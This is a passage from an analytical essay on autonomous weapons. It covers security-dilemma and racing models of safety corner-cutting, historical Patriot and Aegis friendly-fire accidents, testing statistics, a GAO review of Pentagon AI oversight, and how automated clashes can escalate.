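Governments can also leave a possible outcome out of their reasoning. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, quotes a 1903 British army memo about building a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memo covered what would happen if Britain built a line, if Russia built one and if both did, and it favoured building. It omitted the possibility that neither would build, and Jervis notes that this strongly biased the analysis. An argument for autonomous weapons that starts from what rivals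 are already doing can easily omit the same possibility.

### How much can a state afford to wait?

Jervis thought that the fear of being exploited, represented here by *e*, contributes most to the security dilemma. A state that can survive being cheated doesn't have to guess what its rival will do, because it can wait and respond. When Americans debated a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, they disagreed about whether the United States was in that position. Opponents thought it had a large enough margin to be safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead. Supporters thought that letting the Soviets build the bomb first would almost certainly end in catastrophe.

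The rapid spread of drone technology affects both *a* and *e*. If a lead lasts only months, *a* is smaller. If *a* falls from 4 to 0.5 while *r* stays at 1 and *R* at 3, the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game. But each state now needs to be about 86% sure that its rival will hold back before it does the same, because a state that holds back alone still loses 6.

A state that held back would be less exposed if it could catch up within weeks. If *e* were 1, forgoing the weapons would be the better choice whatever the rival did. This is the best argument for researching autonomous weapons without fielding them, although the rival may still fear that the state will suddenly field them.

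Repeating the choice can make restraint worthwhile even in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose both states choose again every year, and each forgoes the weapon until the other builds it, then builds for good. A state that cheats gains 3 in the first year and loses 3 in every year after that. Restraint is the better choice if each government values the coming year at least half as much as the present one and would detect cheating. Jervis suggests breaking a large bargain into a series of small ones, so that neither side risks much on any single step. Rivals might start with a limit on where autonomous drones may fly before they try to agree on numbers or types.

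Agreements can also increase the rewards for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the state that is behind agrees not to pursue one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. In the prisoner's dilemma above, mutual restraint is worth 0 to each state. It would have to be worth more than 3 to each for neither to be tempted to build alone.

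None of this works well if governments misread each other. In 1949, US Secretary of State Dean Acheson told the Senate that only a country planning aggression had reason to fear the new NATO treaty, and a senator compared it to a law against burglary, which worries only burglars. Jervis uses the exchange to illustrate a common failure of empathy, in which a government that considers its own arms obviously defensive takes a rival's alarm as proof of bad intentions. In the border case, the government that installs the update to beat jamming may be sincerely puzzled when its neighbour does the same.

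But the neighbour might really be planning an attack, and a government can understand the security dilemma without knowing whether it is in one. Jervis argues that the British, anxious to avoid another needless war, treated Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances.

### Can anyone tell a defensive drone from an offensive one?

Jervis proposed judging how severe a security dilemma is by whether attacking is easier than defending, and whether weapons for defence look different from weapons for attack. If the weapons look different, a state can protect itself without threatening anyone. The dilemma is worst when the attacker has the advantage and the weapons look alike, and mildest when both conditions are reversed.

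His test of whether the attacker has the advantage involves two questions. Does it take more or less than a dollar of defence to offset a dollar of offence? And, with the forces a state already has, is it better to strike first or to absorb a blow? The cost question has the most influence on arms competition, while the advantage of striking first matters most in a crisis.

Leaders' beliefs about these questions can matter more than the truth. Before 1914, most European governments expected a short war in which the attacker would win, so they armed heavily and felt pressure to move first in the July crisis. Trenches and machine guns then gave the defender an overwhelming advantage. Jervis thought that if governments had known this, they would have rushed to their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory.

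Jervis was writing decades before the war in Ukraine, so applying his tests to drones takes some guesswork. He said the offence has the advantage when it is easier to destroy an enemy's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. By that definition, cheap drones may favour the defender, roughly as machine guns did, even though each drone is an attacking weapon. Drones destroy things without occupying territory, and an advancing army has to move vehicles in the open, where software can find them, while a defending army can hide or dig in. Judged on cost alone, drones seem to favour the attacker, because a long supply road takes so many people to guard.

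Autonomy probably changes this balance less than it changes the value of striking first. Weapons that need no pilots could hit hundreds of airfields, depots and launch crews in the same hour. A government that feared such a strike might want to use its own drones before it lost them. It is unclear how much this pressure would escalate a real crisis, but even a small advantage from striking first would make the border less safe.

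Some drones are hard to classify as defensive or offensive. A Phalanx gun is easy to recognise as a defence because it stays on its ship and has a short range, although a fleet that can shoot down missiles can also sail closer to an enemy's coast. Interceptor drones are fairly easy to recognise too. But a drone that can fly 250 kilometres and identify vehicles could be used to stop an invasion or begin one. Its range and payload give some clue to its purpose, but its software doesn't, because it is hidden. A limit would probably be easiest to agree on if it left fixed defences alone and focused on mobile, long-range weapons.

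Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argues that a defensive advantage can make it harder for states to reassure each other. If defence is clearly the better investment, peaceful and aggressive states alike will buy defensive weapons. Buying them then reveals little about a state's motives, and a state has to make large concessions to show good intentions. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, built a model in which two states choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. In the model, states do best when defence is strongly favoured, because they can deter attacks with few arms. Their welfare falls as attack becomes easier, then rises again when the offensive advantage is large. If that is right, a technology that makes attack somewhat easier could do more harm than one that makes it much easier.

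### What a race does to safety

The payoff game treats a weapon's danger as fixed, but a state in a hurry can make its weapons more dangerous by skipping precautions. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled this choice in *Racing to the Precipice*. They had in mind teams racing to build the first very powerful AI, though they thought the model also fitted other races with a large prize for finishing first.

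Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum µ. The team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's project then succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. A winner that chose a safety level of 0.7 would have a 30% chance of causing one.

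Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team whose rival succeeds gets 1 minus its "enmity", which ranges from 0 for a team that doesn't care who wins to 1 for a team that finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one of *n* equally careful teams lowers its safety by a tiny amount *x*, its chance of winning rises by *x*/µ. Its expected payoff is higher if it wins than if a rival does, by its safety level times its enmity. The extra danger lowers its expected payoff by *x*/*n*, because the team's own safety matters only if it wins, and it has a one in *n* chance of winning. Teams therefore keep cutting safety until it falls to µ/(*n* × enmity), or leave it at 1 if that figure is 1 or more.

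This explains why more rivals make the race more dangerous. Each team expects to win less often, so it expects to pay for its own carelessness less often, while the reward for cutting corners stays the same. With maximum enmity and µ = 2, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows them all |
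|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More surprisingly, the risk also rises as teams have more information. When every team knows all the capabilities, the leader worries only about the runner-up. If it leads by 0.3 and enmity is at its maximum, it chooses a safety level of only 0.3, because at any higher level the runner-up could overtake it by dropping precautions and would find the gamble worthwhile. The leader in a close race therefore takes very few precautions. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the risks, because they know they are likely to lose otherwise.

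There are exceptions. When teams know only their own capability and µ is high, adding teams can lower the risk slightly, because it makes a weak and reckless team less likely to win. When enmity is low, sharing all information can be safer than each team knowing only its own capability.

Later work makes the result about information look less general. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) found that openness can have opposite effects. Rivals may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and drastically cut safety to win. Public information was less risky than private information unless the race was highly decisive, meaning that a small lead in performance made victory much more likely. Competition over small drones doesn't look very decisive, because leads are so short, so the case for preventing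 these rivals from learning each other's capabilities seems weak.

Better safety engineering can leave both states worse off by making them willing to build the weapons. In the payoff game, neither state builds when *r* is 5 and *R* is 8, so neither loses anything. If engineers made the weapons safer, reducing *r* to 1 and *R* to 3, both states would build and each would lose 3.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) describes a more detailed model in which the same thing happens. Two states learn about a technology over time. In each period they can wait, use a weaker version they understand well, or use the strongest version they can make. In one example with fairly low enmity, states that haven't mastered the technology avoid the strongest version when each use carries more than about a 20% risk of disaster. Below about 17%, they use it every time. A modest improvement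 in safety can therefore raise the total risk, although further improvements lower it again.

Stafford and colleagues gave the example of autonomous weapons. The major military powers, they wrote, had held back from fielding fully autonomous weapons for fear of terrible mistakes, and partial progress on safety might persuade governments to deploy them while serious risks remained. The attack on Zaporizhzhia suggests that Russia no longer holds back. When enmity is high and states already use their riskiest weapons, safety improvements are much more likely to reduce the total harm, because they can undermine little remaining restraint. Research that made Russian and Ukrainian targeting software less likely to mistake an apartment building for a fuel tank would probably save lives. If two countries had not yet deployed such software, the same research might also do harm by encouraging them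 to deploy it.

The two models give different results for close races. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a narrow lead is dangerous when everyone can see it. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a state that is behind a bitter enemy, but not hopelessly so, may take more risks than it would if it caught up. The difference seems to arise largely because, in the later model, a state that catches up can use its better knowledge to get the same performance more safely, or wait until it understands the technology fully.

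Neither model uses data from real weapons programmes, so their percentages only illustrate how the incentives work. Reducing enmity looks like the most dependable remedy, because more enmity never makes a race safer in either model. In the two-team example above, halving enmity cuts the risk from 33% to 19% when teams know only their own capability, and from 42% to 23% when they know everything.

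### Is it an arms race?

Many politicians and journalists talk about an AI arms race. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, thinks the phrase is wrong. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition of an arms race, in which competition between two rivals of comparable strength makes both raise their military spending abnormally fast. Military spending has normally grown about 4 to 5% a year after inflation, but in an arms race it grows more than 10%, and sometimes 20 or 25%. One estimate put American military research on AI at $5 billion in 2020, about 0.7% of the Pentagon's budget. Scharre adds that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile.

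He is right about the definition, at least on the figures he had. But spending may be a poor guide to the danger of autonomous weapons. A government with thousands of piloted drones might make them autonomous with cheap computers and a software update. Two countries could do this in response to each other without any visible change in their budgets. When Kempkey and colleagues write that "arms race dynamics are already observable", they seem to use the term more loosely, for rivals that spur each other on.

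Scharre accepts that rivals spur each other on, but he thinks "security dilemma" describes the situation better than "arms race". He warns that militaries may automate more and more just to keep up with each other's speed. He also advises officials against talking about an arms race, since this may encourage other countries to take shortcuts. His advice fits the assurance game, in which restraint depends on each side's confidence in the other. If a government announces that it is in a race, its rivals have good reason to lower their estimate of *p*.

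The label would matter more if arms races reliably led to war, but the evidence is mixed. Since Wallace's 1979 article on arms races and escalation, political scientists have argued about how to define a race and how to separate its effects from those of the rivalry behind it. States that expect to fight tend to arm first, so a race can come before a war without causing it. The two best-known races ended differently. Britain and Germany went to war in 1914 after years of competitive shipbuilding, while the United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly, though false alarms brought them close to nuclear war.

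Even the British and German case is weaker evidence than it looks. According to Jervis, nobody believed either navy could win by striking first, because submarines, mines and coastal forts protected them, so both fleets prepared to defend themselves. The pressure to attack came from the armies, which expected the side that moved first to win. This suggests that how fast states arm matters less than whether their new weapons seem to reward a first strike.

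Fear of falling behind can also lead a state to start a preventive war. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note that states have gone to war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, and that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two rivals could each believe that they were ahead and could win. They are writing about a race for AI far more capable than people, and they see reasons to doubt that states would start a preventive war even over that. States should have even less motive to start one over small drones, because nobody has managed to keep a large lead. But it is also hard to tell who is stronger in drones, since so much depends on hidden software.

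Scharre's more immediate worry is corner-cutting on safety. His example is the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. It crashed four times during development, killing 30 service members. Government investigators found that schedule pressure had led the programme to run only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow problem. The same problem later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme's manager said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than finishing the tests. No foreign rival was racing to build the same aircraft, so competition isn't the only cause of rushed testing, though it would presumably make it worse.

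Armies do have reasons to be careful. Commanders want weapons that work and forces that obey them, and military equipment often has to meet tougher standards than commercial equipment. But Scharre argues that slow bureaucracies offer no added protection. The F-35 fighter took 25 years from conception to first operational deployment, yet it went into production before its first test flight.

Armed forces also accept a level of accidents that few other employers would. From 2006 to 2020, accidents accounted for nearly 32% of deaths among American service members. When a crewed aircraft fails, the people who die usually belong to the organisation that built or bought it, which gives that organisation a strong reason to find out why. An autonomous drone has no crew, so the victims of its failure may be civilians or another country's soldiers, and an army that skipped the tests may feel much less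 pressure to go back and do them.

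## How do autonomous weapons fail?

Investigators best understand accidents involving highly automated weapons that people were still supervising, because those accidents left crews to interview and computer records to replay. A weapon that chooses its own target far from its operators leaves less evidence. The wreckage in Zaporizhzhia showed what the Russian drone's makers had trained it to attack, but not why it missed. The cause could have been faulty recognition, poor steering or damage in flight.

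### Two Patriot shootdowns

The Patriot is an American air-defence system. Its radar detects and identifies objects in the sky, and its computer calculates where a missile could intercept them. Raytheon, the manufacturer, describes this as automated operation that a human can override, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries were assigned to stop short-range ballistic missiles. They could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars much as the Harpy does.

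On 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*, the battery had wrongly identified the jet as an Iraqi anti-radiation missile. The Tornado carried equipment that answers a coded radio challenge to show that an aircraft is friendly, but the equipment failed. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that British investigators suspected a power loss that the crew could not have noticed because everything appeared to be working.

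The battery was also cut off from other units, because parts of its communications system were still on their way to the Gulf, according to FlightGlobal. Reports of the accident call this "autonomous mode", meaning that the battery was working alone, but a person still had to approve each shot. Its newly trained operators accepted the computer's identification and fired. The junior defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) told Parliament that the accident had no single cause.

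The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the identification problem extended well beyond one aircraft. The coalition's friend-or-foe system had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had been determined enough to fix it.

After the first accident, commanders kept Patriots on standby to stop them from firing automatically. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) describes how this precaution failed on 2 April. A battery's radar reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of electromagnetic interference. The operator switched the battery from standby to ready, to prepare for a possible shot. But the battery was in automatic mode, so the switch caused it to fire. Its missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

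Army investigators never established why the missile hit that jet. Scharre suggests that the F/A-18 may have been nearby when the missile's seeker switched on. The Defense Science Board, in a briefer account, wrote that the system had classified the jet itself as a ballistic missile. In both accounts, no one in the crew decided to shoot at an aircraft.

Accounts differ somewhat on how much the crews were at fault. An internal Army investigation criticised a culture of "trusting the system without question". Psychologists call this over-reliance automation bias. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* traces the problem partly to designers who automate every function they can and leave people to catch the computer's mistakes, a task people find difficult.

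Training made this worse. Patriot officers had spent 12 years preparing mainly for ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the sky had weakened, according to an Army briefing cited in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). In Iraq, there were about 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile that the Patriots engaged. Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of such systems when he wrote *Patriot Wars* (2017), concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system" (quoted in Breaking Defense, 2017).

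*Machine Failing* (2024) argues that a better Army culture would not have prevented the computer's malfunction, because the real problem was a disconnect between the soldiers who used the software and the contractors who wrote it. The second shootdown supports this view, since a display that made the firing mode obvious might have prevented it. The first shootdown fits it less well, because a more sceptical crew could have refused to fire on the Tornado. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, and said this would require changes to the software, displays and training.

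*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, compares Patriot with the US Navy's Aegis air-defence system and concludes that organisations can use the same technology in very different ways. Their efforts to reduce automation bias can succeed, though accidents remain possible.

### An airliner and a runaway gun

The USS Vincennes, an Aegis ship, had already made a far deadlier mistake on 3 July 1988. While fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz, it shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's inquiry for the US Navy found from the ship's computer records that the airliner was climbing. But members of the crew had reported a plane descending towards them, and they took it for an F-14 fighter. An operator had also picked up a military identification code, probably from another aircraft at Bandar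 Abbas, the joint civil and military airport where the flight began. Under pressure, the crew seem to have read the data to fit what they expected.

In this case the automated system had the right information, but the person who had to approve the shot was wrong. The physicist Mark Gubrud, who campaigns for a ban on autonomous weapons, writes in IEEE Spectrum's *Why Should We Ban Autonomous Weapons?* that human error seems to have been decisive, but he also blames excessive reliance on complex automation under time pressure. *Machine Failing* puts more weight on the choices that senior officials and contractors made about software, while granting that human error played a part. For example, the ship's large screens didn't show altitude, so the crew had to read numbers off a smaller one and work out for themselves whether the plane was climbing. Human approval is a much weaker safeguard when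 the person can see only what the machine displays.

In October 2007 a computer-linked anti-aircraft gun swung round during an exercise at Lohatla, a South African army training ground, and killed nine soldiers. South African officials later attributed the accident to a mechanical fault, although early press reports had suspected the computer. The gun hadn't chosen anyone as a target, so the accident is a poor example of software going out of control, though people often cite it as one. It does show how many people a fast-firing weapon can kill before anyone has time to react.

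### How small faults combine

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have accidents however careful their operators are. He called these "normal accidents" because they follow from how a system is built, even if they are rare. The systems most at risk have many parts that can affect each other in unexpected ways. They are also tightly coupled, meaning one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in.

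His main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, which Scharre retells. A leaky seal let moisture into an unrelated system, which shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left one of their valves closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have warned the operators. Pressure rose until a relief valve opened, but the valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, and its warning light failed. All this took 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the open one, and some of their actions in the meantime made things worse.

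The Patriot accidents followed a similar pattern. Faulty identification would have done no harm if the Tornado's equipment had responded or the crew had refused to fire, nor would a false track if the battery had been in another mode. A weapon that needs no approval leaves fewer chances to stop an error, because its software can misidentify a target and attack it without waiting for anyone.

Perrow's theory is less helpful for estimating how often accidents will happen. An accident can be inevitable over a long enough period and still happen only once a century. Scharre acknowledges that organisations have made accidents rare in aviation and nuclear power, and that nobody can accurately predict the accident rate of a very complex system. So the theory is a good reason to expect some failures from autonomous weapons, but it can't show that there would be too many.

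### Surprises and enemies

Some weapons fail because they encounter situations their makers never tested. Scharre describes eight F-22 fighters crossing the Pacific on their first deployment there. All their onboard computers shut down when they reached the international date line, and the Air Force nearly lost the aircraft. The engineers certainly knew about the date line, but their tests had not revealed how it would affect the software.

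Software that learns from examples can fail in stranger ways. In a 2015 experiment that Scharre cites, researchers produced images that looked to people like static or wavy lines, but image-recognition software identified them as animals or other objects with more than 99.6% confidence. The software usually recognised ordinary objects about as well as people do. A commander would have trouble predicting such mistakes because they are so unlike human ones, and the software's confidence scores did not reveal them.

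Enemies will look for such weaknesses. They can hack the software, feed the sensors false data (spoofing) or exploit a weapon's predictable behaviour. In 2015 two hackers showed that they could take control of a car's brakes, steering and transmission while it was on the road. Exploiting predictable behaviour doesn't require access to the code. Russian troops painted zebra stripes on their trucks to try to make Ukrainian drones overlook them. A more ambitious enemy could try to trick a drone into attacking its own side.

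People are harder to fool with false instructions than drones are. If a soldier received a radio order to attack friendly troops, or coordinates that turned out to be his own base, he would probably suspect a mistake or a ruse. A drone would detect the problem only if its programmers had anticipated the trick.

### How much harm before someone steps in

Scharre argues that the danger of an autonomous weapon depends less on how often it fails than on how much damage it can do before someone stops it. This "damage potential" increases with the size of the warhead, the number of shots the weapon carries, how fast it can fire, how far it can travel, and how long people take to correct it after its first mistake.

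He compares four weapons for destroying radars, two of them hypothetical, and supposes that all four use the same software with the same fault.

| Weapon | What a person approves | Wrong targets hit before a person can intervene |
|---|---|---|
| HARM, a homing missile | A shot at a particular radar | One at most |
| Harpy, a loitering munition | A launch into an area | Up to one for each Harpy already in the air |
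| Drone that asks before each shot | Each target | One at most |
| Drone that doesn't ask | The mission | As many as it has missiles |

The HARM flies for about four and a half minutes, so it has little time to find the wrong target. The Harpy can fly for more than two and a half hours according to Scharre, or nine hours according to The Verge. The drone that asks for approval can search for just as long without the same danger, because it sends its operator a picture of each radar before firing. The operator might approve a wrong target, as the Patriot crew did, but could stop the drone before it attacked another.

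A hypothetical drone carries eight missiles and attacks a target every two minutes. If a supervisor stops it five minutes after its first mistake, it will have attacked three wrong targets. With no link to a supervisor, it could attack eight. A fleet of 50 such drones could attack 150 wrong targets with a supervisor and 400 without one.

This example assumes that all 50 drones go wrong together and that supervisors stop them all after the same delay. The Patriot shootdowns show that supervisors don't always prevent the first mistake, but people regained control of the weapons quickly after each one. Scharre thinks a fully autonomous version would probably have repeated the Tornado mistake, because it would have kept encountering friendly aircraft whose identification equipment did not respond. Patriot batteries had repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft in training.

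### One flaw in a thousand weapons

An average error rate can hide the danger of a shared flaw. Suppose an army launches 1,000 autonomous weapons and each has a 0.5% chance of attacking the wrong target. If their errors are independent, the army should expect about five wrong attacks, and would see more than 12 in roughly one of every 500 such operations.

Now suppose that the weapons all run the same software, which works perfectly except in one unusual condition, such as a particular pattern of glare. This condition arises in 0.5% of operations and makes every weapon attack the wrong target. The expected number of errors per operation is still five (0.5% of 1,000), but one operation in 200 has 1,000 errors and the rest have none.

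| | Independent errors | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Expected errors | 5 | 5 |
| Chance of no errors | 0.7% | 99.5% |
| Chance of 1,000 errors | Practically zero | 0.5% |

The shared flaw is also easier to miss. An army whose weapons made about five mistakes in every operation would soon notice the problem. With the shared flaw, it would have about a 61% chance of seeing no mistakes in 100 operations.

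Engineers call it a common-mode failure when a single event disables things that seem independent. At Fukushima in 2011, a tsunami came over the nuclear plant's protective walls and knocked out 12 of its 13 backup generators. Having many generators did little good, because most of them stood on low ground.

Real fleets probably fall somewhere between the two columns. Weapons with the same software will be in different places and receive different sensor input, so a flaw may affect only some of them. Ukraine's AI drones also come from many companies, so they are less likely to all fail at once. But if many of the companies rely on the same open-source software, their drones may share more weaknesses than their brands suggest.

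According to Scharre, human diversity protects an army from mass failure, because thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make the same mistake at the same time. This seems right, but it can be overstated. Patriot crews' mistakes were not fully independent, because the crews had all learned to trust the same software and to concentrate on the same kind of threat.

### What testing can show

A long run of successful tests sets an upper limit on how often a weapon fails. If each trial is independent and the weapon fails with probability *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers can reject any *p* that makes this chance less than 5%. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives an upper limit of about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

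If a weapon went through 600 trials without a failure, that would show, with 95% confidence, that its failure rate is below about 0.5%. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure. Small tests show very little. In the Ukrainian trial of guided drones, each company had three attempts. At the same confidence level, even a drone that hit all three times might still miss up to 63% of the time.

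Even a very low failure rate can matter when a system has many opportunities to make a mistake. The Defense Science Board noted that about 60 Patriot batteries had operated during 41,000 coalition flights, so batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If they made three million such observations, a rate of one dangerous mistake per million would result in three dangerous mistakes.

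The rule of three also applies only to the conditions that the testers tried. Six hundred flights over the same field on the same day are nowhere near 600 independent trials. To find a flaw that all its weapons share, an army has to test under more conditions, because testing more copies of the weapon won't help. It would need about 600 conditions, drawn fairly from real operations, to rule out a flaw triggered by a condition that arises 0.5% of the time. An enemy won't choose his tricks at random, so no sample of ordinary conditions can establish how often he will succeed.

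Software updates may also introduce new flaws. If equipment in Ukraine can go out of date within three months, as the Azov officer said, developers have little time to finish a long series of tests before they have to start again.

Reading the code more carefully can remove some errors, but in large programs many are likely to remain. Scharre cites an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, which rigorous testing has reduced to between 0.1 and 0.5 in some cases. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, so even at those rates it would contain 2,000 to 10,000 errors, though most may be harmless. NASA eliminated the errors in the space shuttle's code, but the shuttle had only about 500,000 lines, and the work needed teams of engineers. The US Air Force's chief scientist concluded in 2015 that autonomous software has too many possible states to test them all.

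### The Pentagon's own checks

On 14 October 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, published a review of how the Pentagon manages AI. It surveyed officials about ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Some help identify targets, and others process surveillance or support tactical decisions, so the survey covers more than autonomous weapons.

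KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* reports that officials on six projects said their teams had identified risks in using the systems in operations. A team that has found risks may be better prepared than one that hasn't looked. But officials on four projects said the requirements for their systems weren't aligned with the Pentagon's six tenets for responsible AI, and three officials didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. The last answer is probably the most worrying, because monitoring is how an army would discover failures that didn't appear in its tests.

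The survey is small and does not show how often the systems fail. Some of the projects were at an early stage. Most officials reported at least initial steps towards following the tenets, which are guidance from a 2021 memo and not formal instructions. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* describes the respondents as ten parts of the department, while KJZZ describes them as ten officials, so it is unclear whether each answer was an office's considered position or what one person knew.

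Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports the GAO's finding that the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. By April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI were still incomplete. A council for sharing solutions did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025, and four parts of the department told the GAO that they had problems in that period which more collaboration could have eased.

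The Pentagon agreed to write a charter for the council and to address the staffing problem, but by 22 October it had done neither. When Hegseth set out his priorities in January, he said that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment", by which he presumably meant AI that doesn't do quite what its users want. His reasoning resembles that of the hurried teams in the racing models. He may be right about some office software, but the rule is much riskier for weapons that can repeat a mistake many times before anyone notices.

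### Do people do any better?

People also make terrible mistakes in war, and a carefully designed weapon might make fewer. Soldiers get tired and frightened, and some commit atrocities. The congressional AI commission, NSCAI, argued that autonomous weapons could reduce accidental attacks and civilian casualties if properly designed, tested and used. CNA's *AI and Autonomy in War* also urges governments discussing the risks of AI to consider how it might improve the conduct of war. It is reasonable to hope for these benefits, but they are not measured results.

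Direct comparisons are scarce. The Patriot's record in Iraq is useful, but its rate of friendly fire is very different when measured per engagement than per flight. Two of the 11 engagements by American batteries destroyed friendly aircraft, a rate of 18%. Those two losses amount to about one in 20,500 coalition flights. Patriots also engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, which no crew aiming by hand could have done fast enough. None of those missiles killed anyone or caused damage.

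Nobody knows how many friendly jets a less automated system would have hit while doing the same job. People made similar mistakes in the same war. Shortly after the Tornado was lost, a Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and destroyed its radar, but no one died. The incident isn't clear evidence for or against automation, because the pilot made his mistake in response to a machine's error.

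A better comparison would test people, software and the two together on the same targets in the same conditions. Scharre expects the combination to do best where there is time for it. American bases use C-RAM to shoot down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. Its computers track the rounds, aim the gun and mark areas around friendly aircraft where it must not fire, but a person checks each target and presses a button before the gun shoots. The software is better than a person at keeping track of aircraft, and the person may notice something that the software's designers never considered.

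A person can also catch a mistake in the mission itself. During the Kosovo war in 1999, an American airman was steering a bomb towards what he had been told was a Serbian radar. About three seconds before impact, he saw that the target looked like a church and steered the bomb into an empty field. A weapon trained to recognise radars might also have avoided the church, but one that just flew to the coordinates would have hit it.

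A human check helps less when time is short, as it is for a ship's defensive guns. Scharre notes that in chess games with only 30 to 60 seconds per move, a human partner added nothing to a computer's play and might introduce errors.

Even good data on average error rates wouldn't settle the matter. Suppose people attack the wrong target 1% of the time and make their mistakes independently, while a fleet of autonomous weapons has the shared flaw described above. Over 1,000 attacks, people would make ten mistakes on average and the weapons five. The weapons are the better choice unless 1,000 mistakes at once would be more than twice as bad as 1,000 separate ones. They might not be that much worse in the middle of a long war, but they easily could be on a tense border in peacetime, where the other country might take them for the start of an invasion.

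## Could autonomous weapons cause a war nobody intended?

An autonomous weapon that attacks the wrong target may kill only a few people. The mistake becomes much more dangerous if the other side's weapons respond automatically, and the first side's weapons respond to that.

Suppose both armies in the border case have installed the update, and a political crisis has put them on alert. Their drones fly at 120 kilometres an hour. The timetable below is invented. It starts with a navigation error, after which every weapon does what its army programmed it to do.

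| Minutes | Event | How it looks to the other side |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | Jamming sends a northern patrol drone across the border | An armed drone has entered southern airspace |
| 0:10 | A southern gun on its automatic setting shoots the drone down | The south has fired on a routine patrol |
| 2:40 | Northern drones five kilometres away, set to attack any gun that fires on a patrol, destroy the gun and kill its crew of three | The north is destroying air defences, as an invader would |
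| 12:40 | Southern drones fly 20 kilometres to the northern launch site and kill 12 soldiers | The south is attacking troops on northern soil |
| 15:00 | Both defence ministers receive their first full reports | The rival has killed our soldiers |

Neither minister ordered this clash, and neither can easily tell that the other didn't. They could still agree to stop, because a clash like this becomes a war only if governments decide to continue it. Autonomous weapons are therefore more likely to start a fight that nobody ordered than to wage a whole war by themselves. But the ministers would have to decide quickly, with soldiers already dead and a misleading account of how the fighting started.

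When ships or aircraft from rival countries meet today, their crews follow rules. Tom Shugart, a retired American submarine commander who ran a wargame on uncrewed craft, found that many of these rules don't fit uncrewed vessels. Breaking Defense reported that some agreements require precautions an uncrewed ship can't take, such as keeping lookouts on duty around the clock. Others cover only craft with people on board.

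Whether a clash dies out depends on the average number of further attacks that each attack triggers. If that average, *m*, is less than 1, the expected total number of attacks, including the first, is 1/(1 − *m*). An average of 0.5 gives two attacks, and an average of 0.9 gives ten. If *m* is above 1, the clash can keep growing until the weapons run out or somebody stops it. A supervisor who blocked half of all replies would reduce an *m* of 1.1 to 0.55, and the expected total would then be about two attacks. Nobody knows the value of *m* for any pair of armies. It probably rises in a crisis, because commanders who expect an attack are more willing to let their weapons fire automatically.

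### What the flash crash can teach

The "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 is the usual comparison for such a chain reaction. Many of the trading programs followed sensible rules, but some sold because others were selling. Sauer (2016), in *Stopping 'Killer Robots'*, draws a similar lesson from trading algorithms and warns that hostile swarms could turn a crisis into a war.

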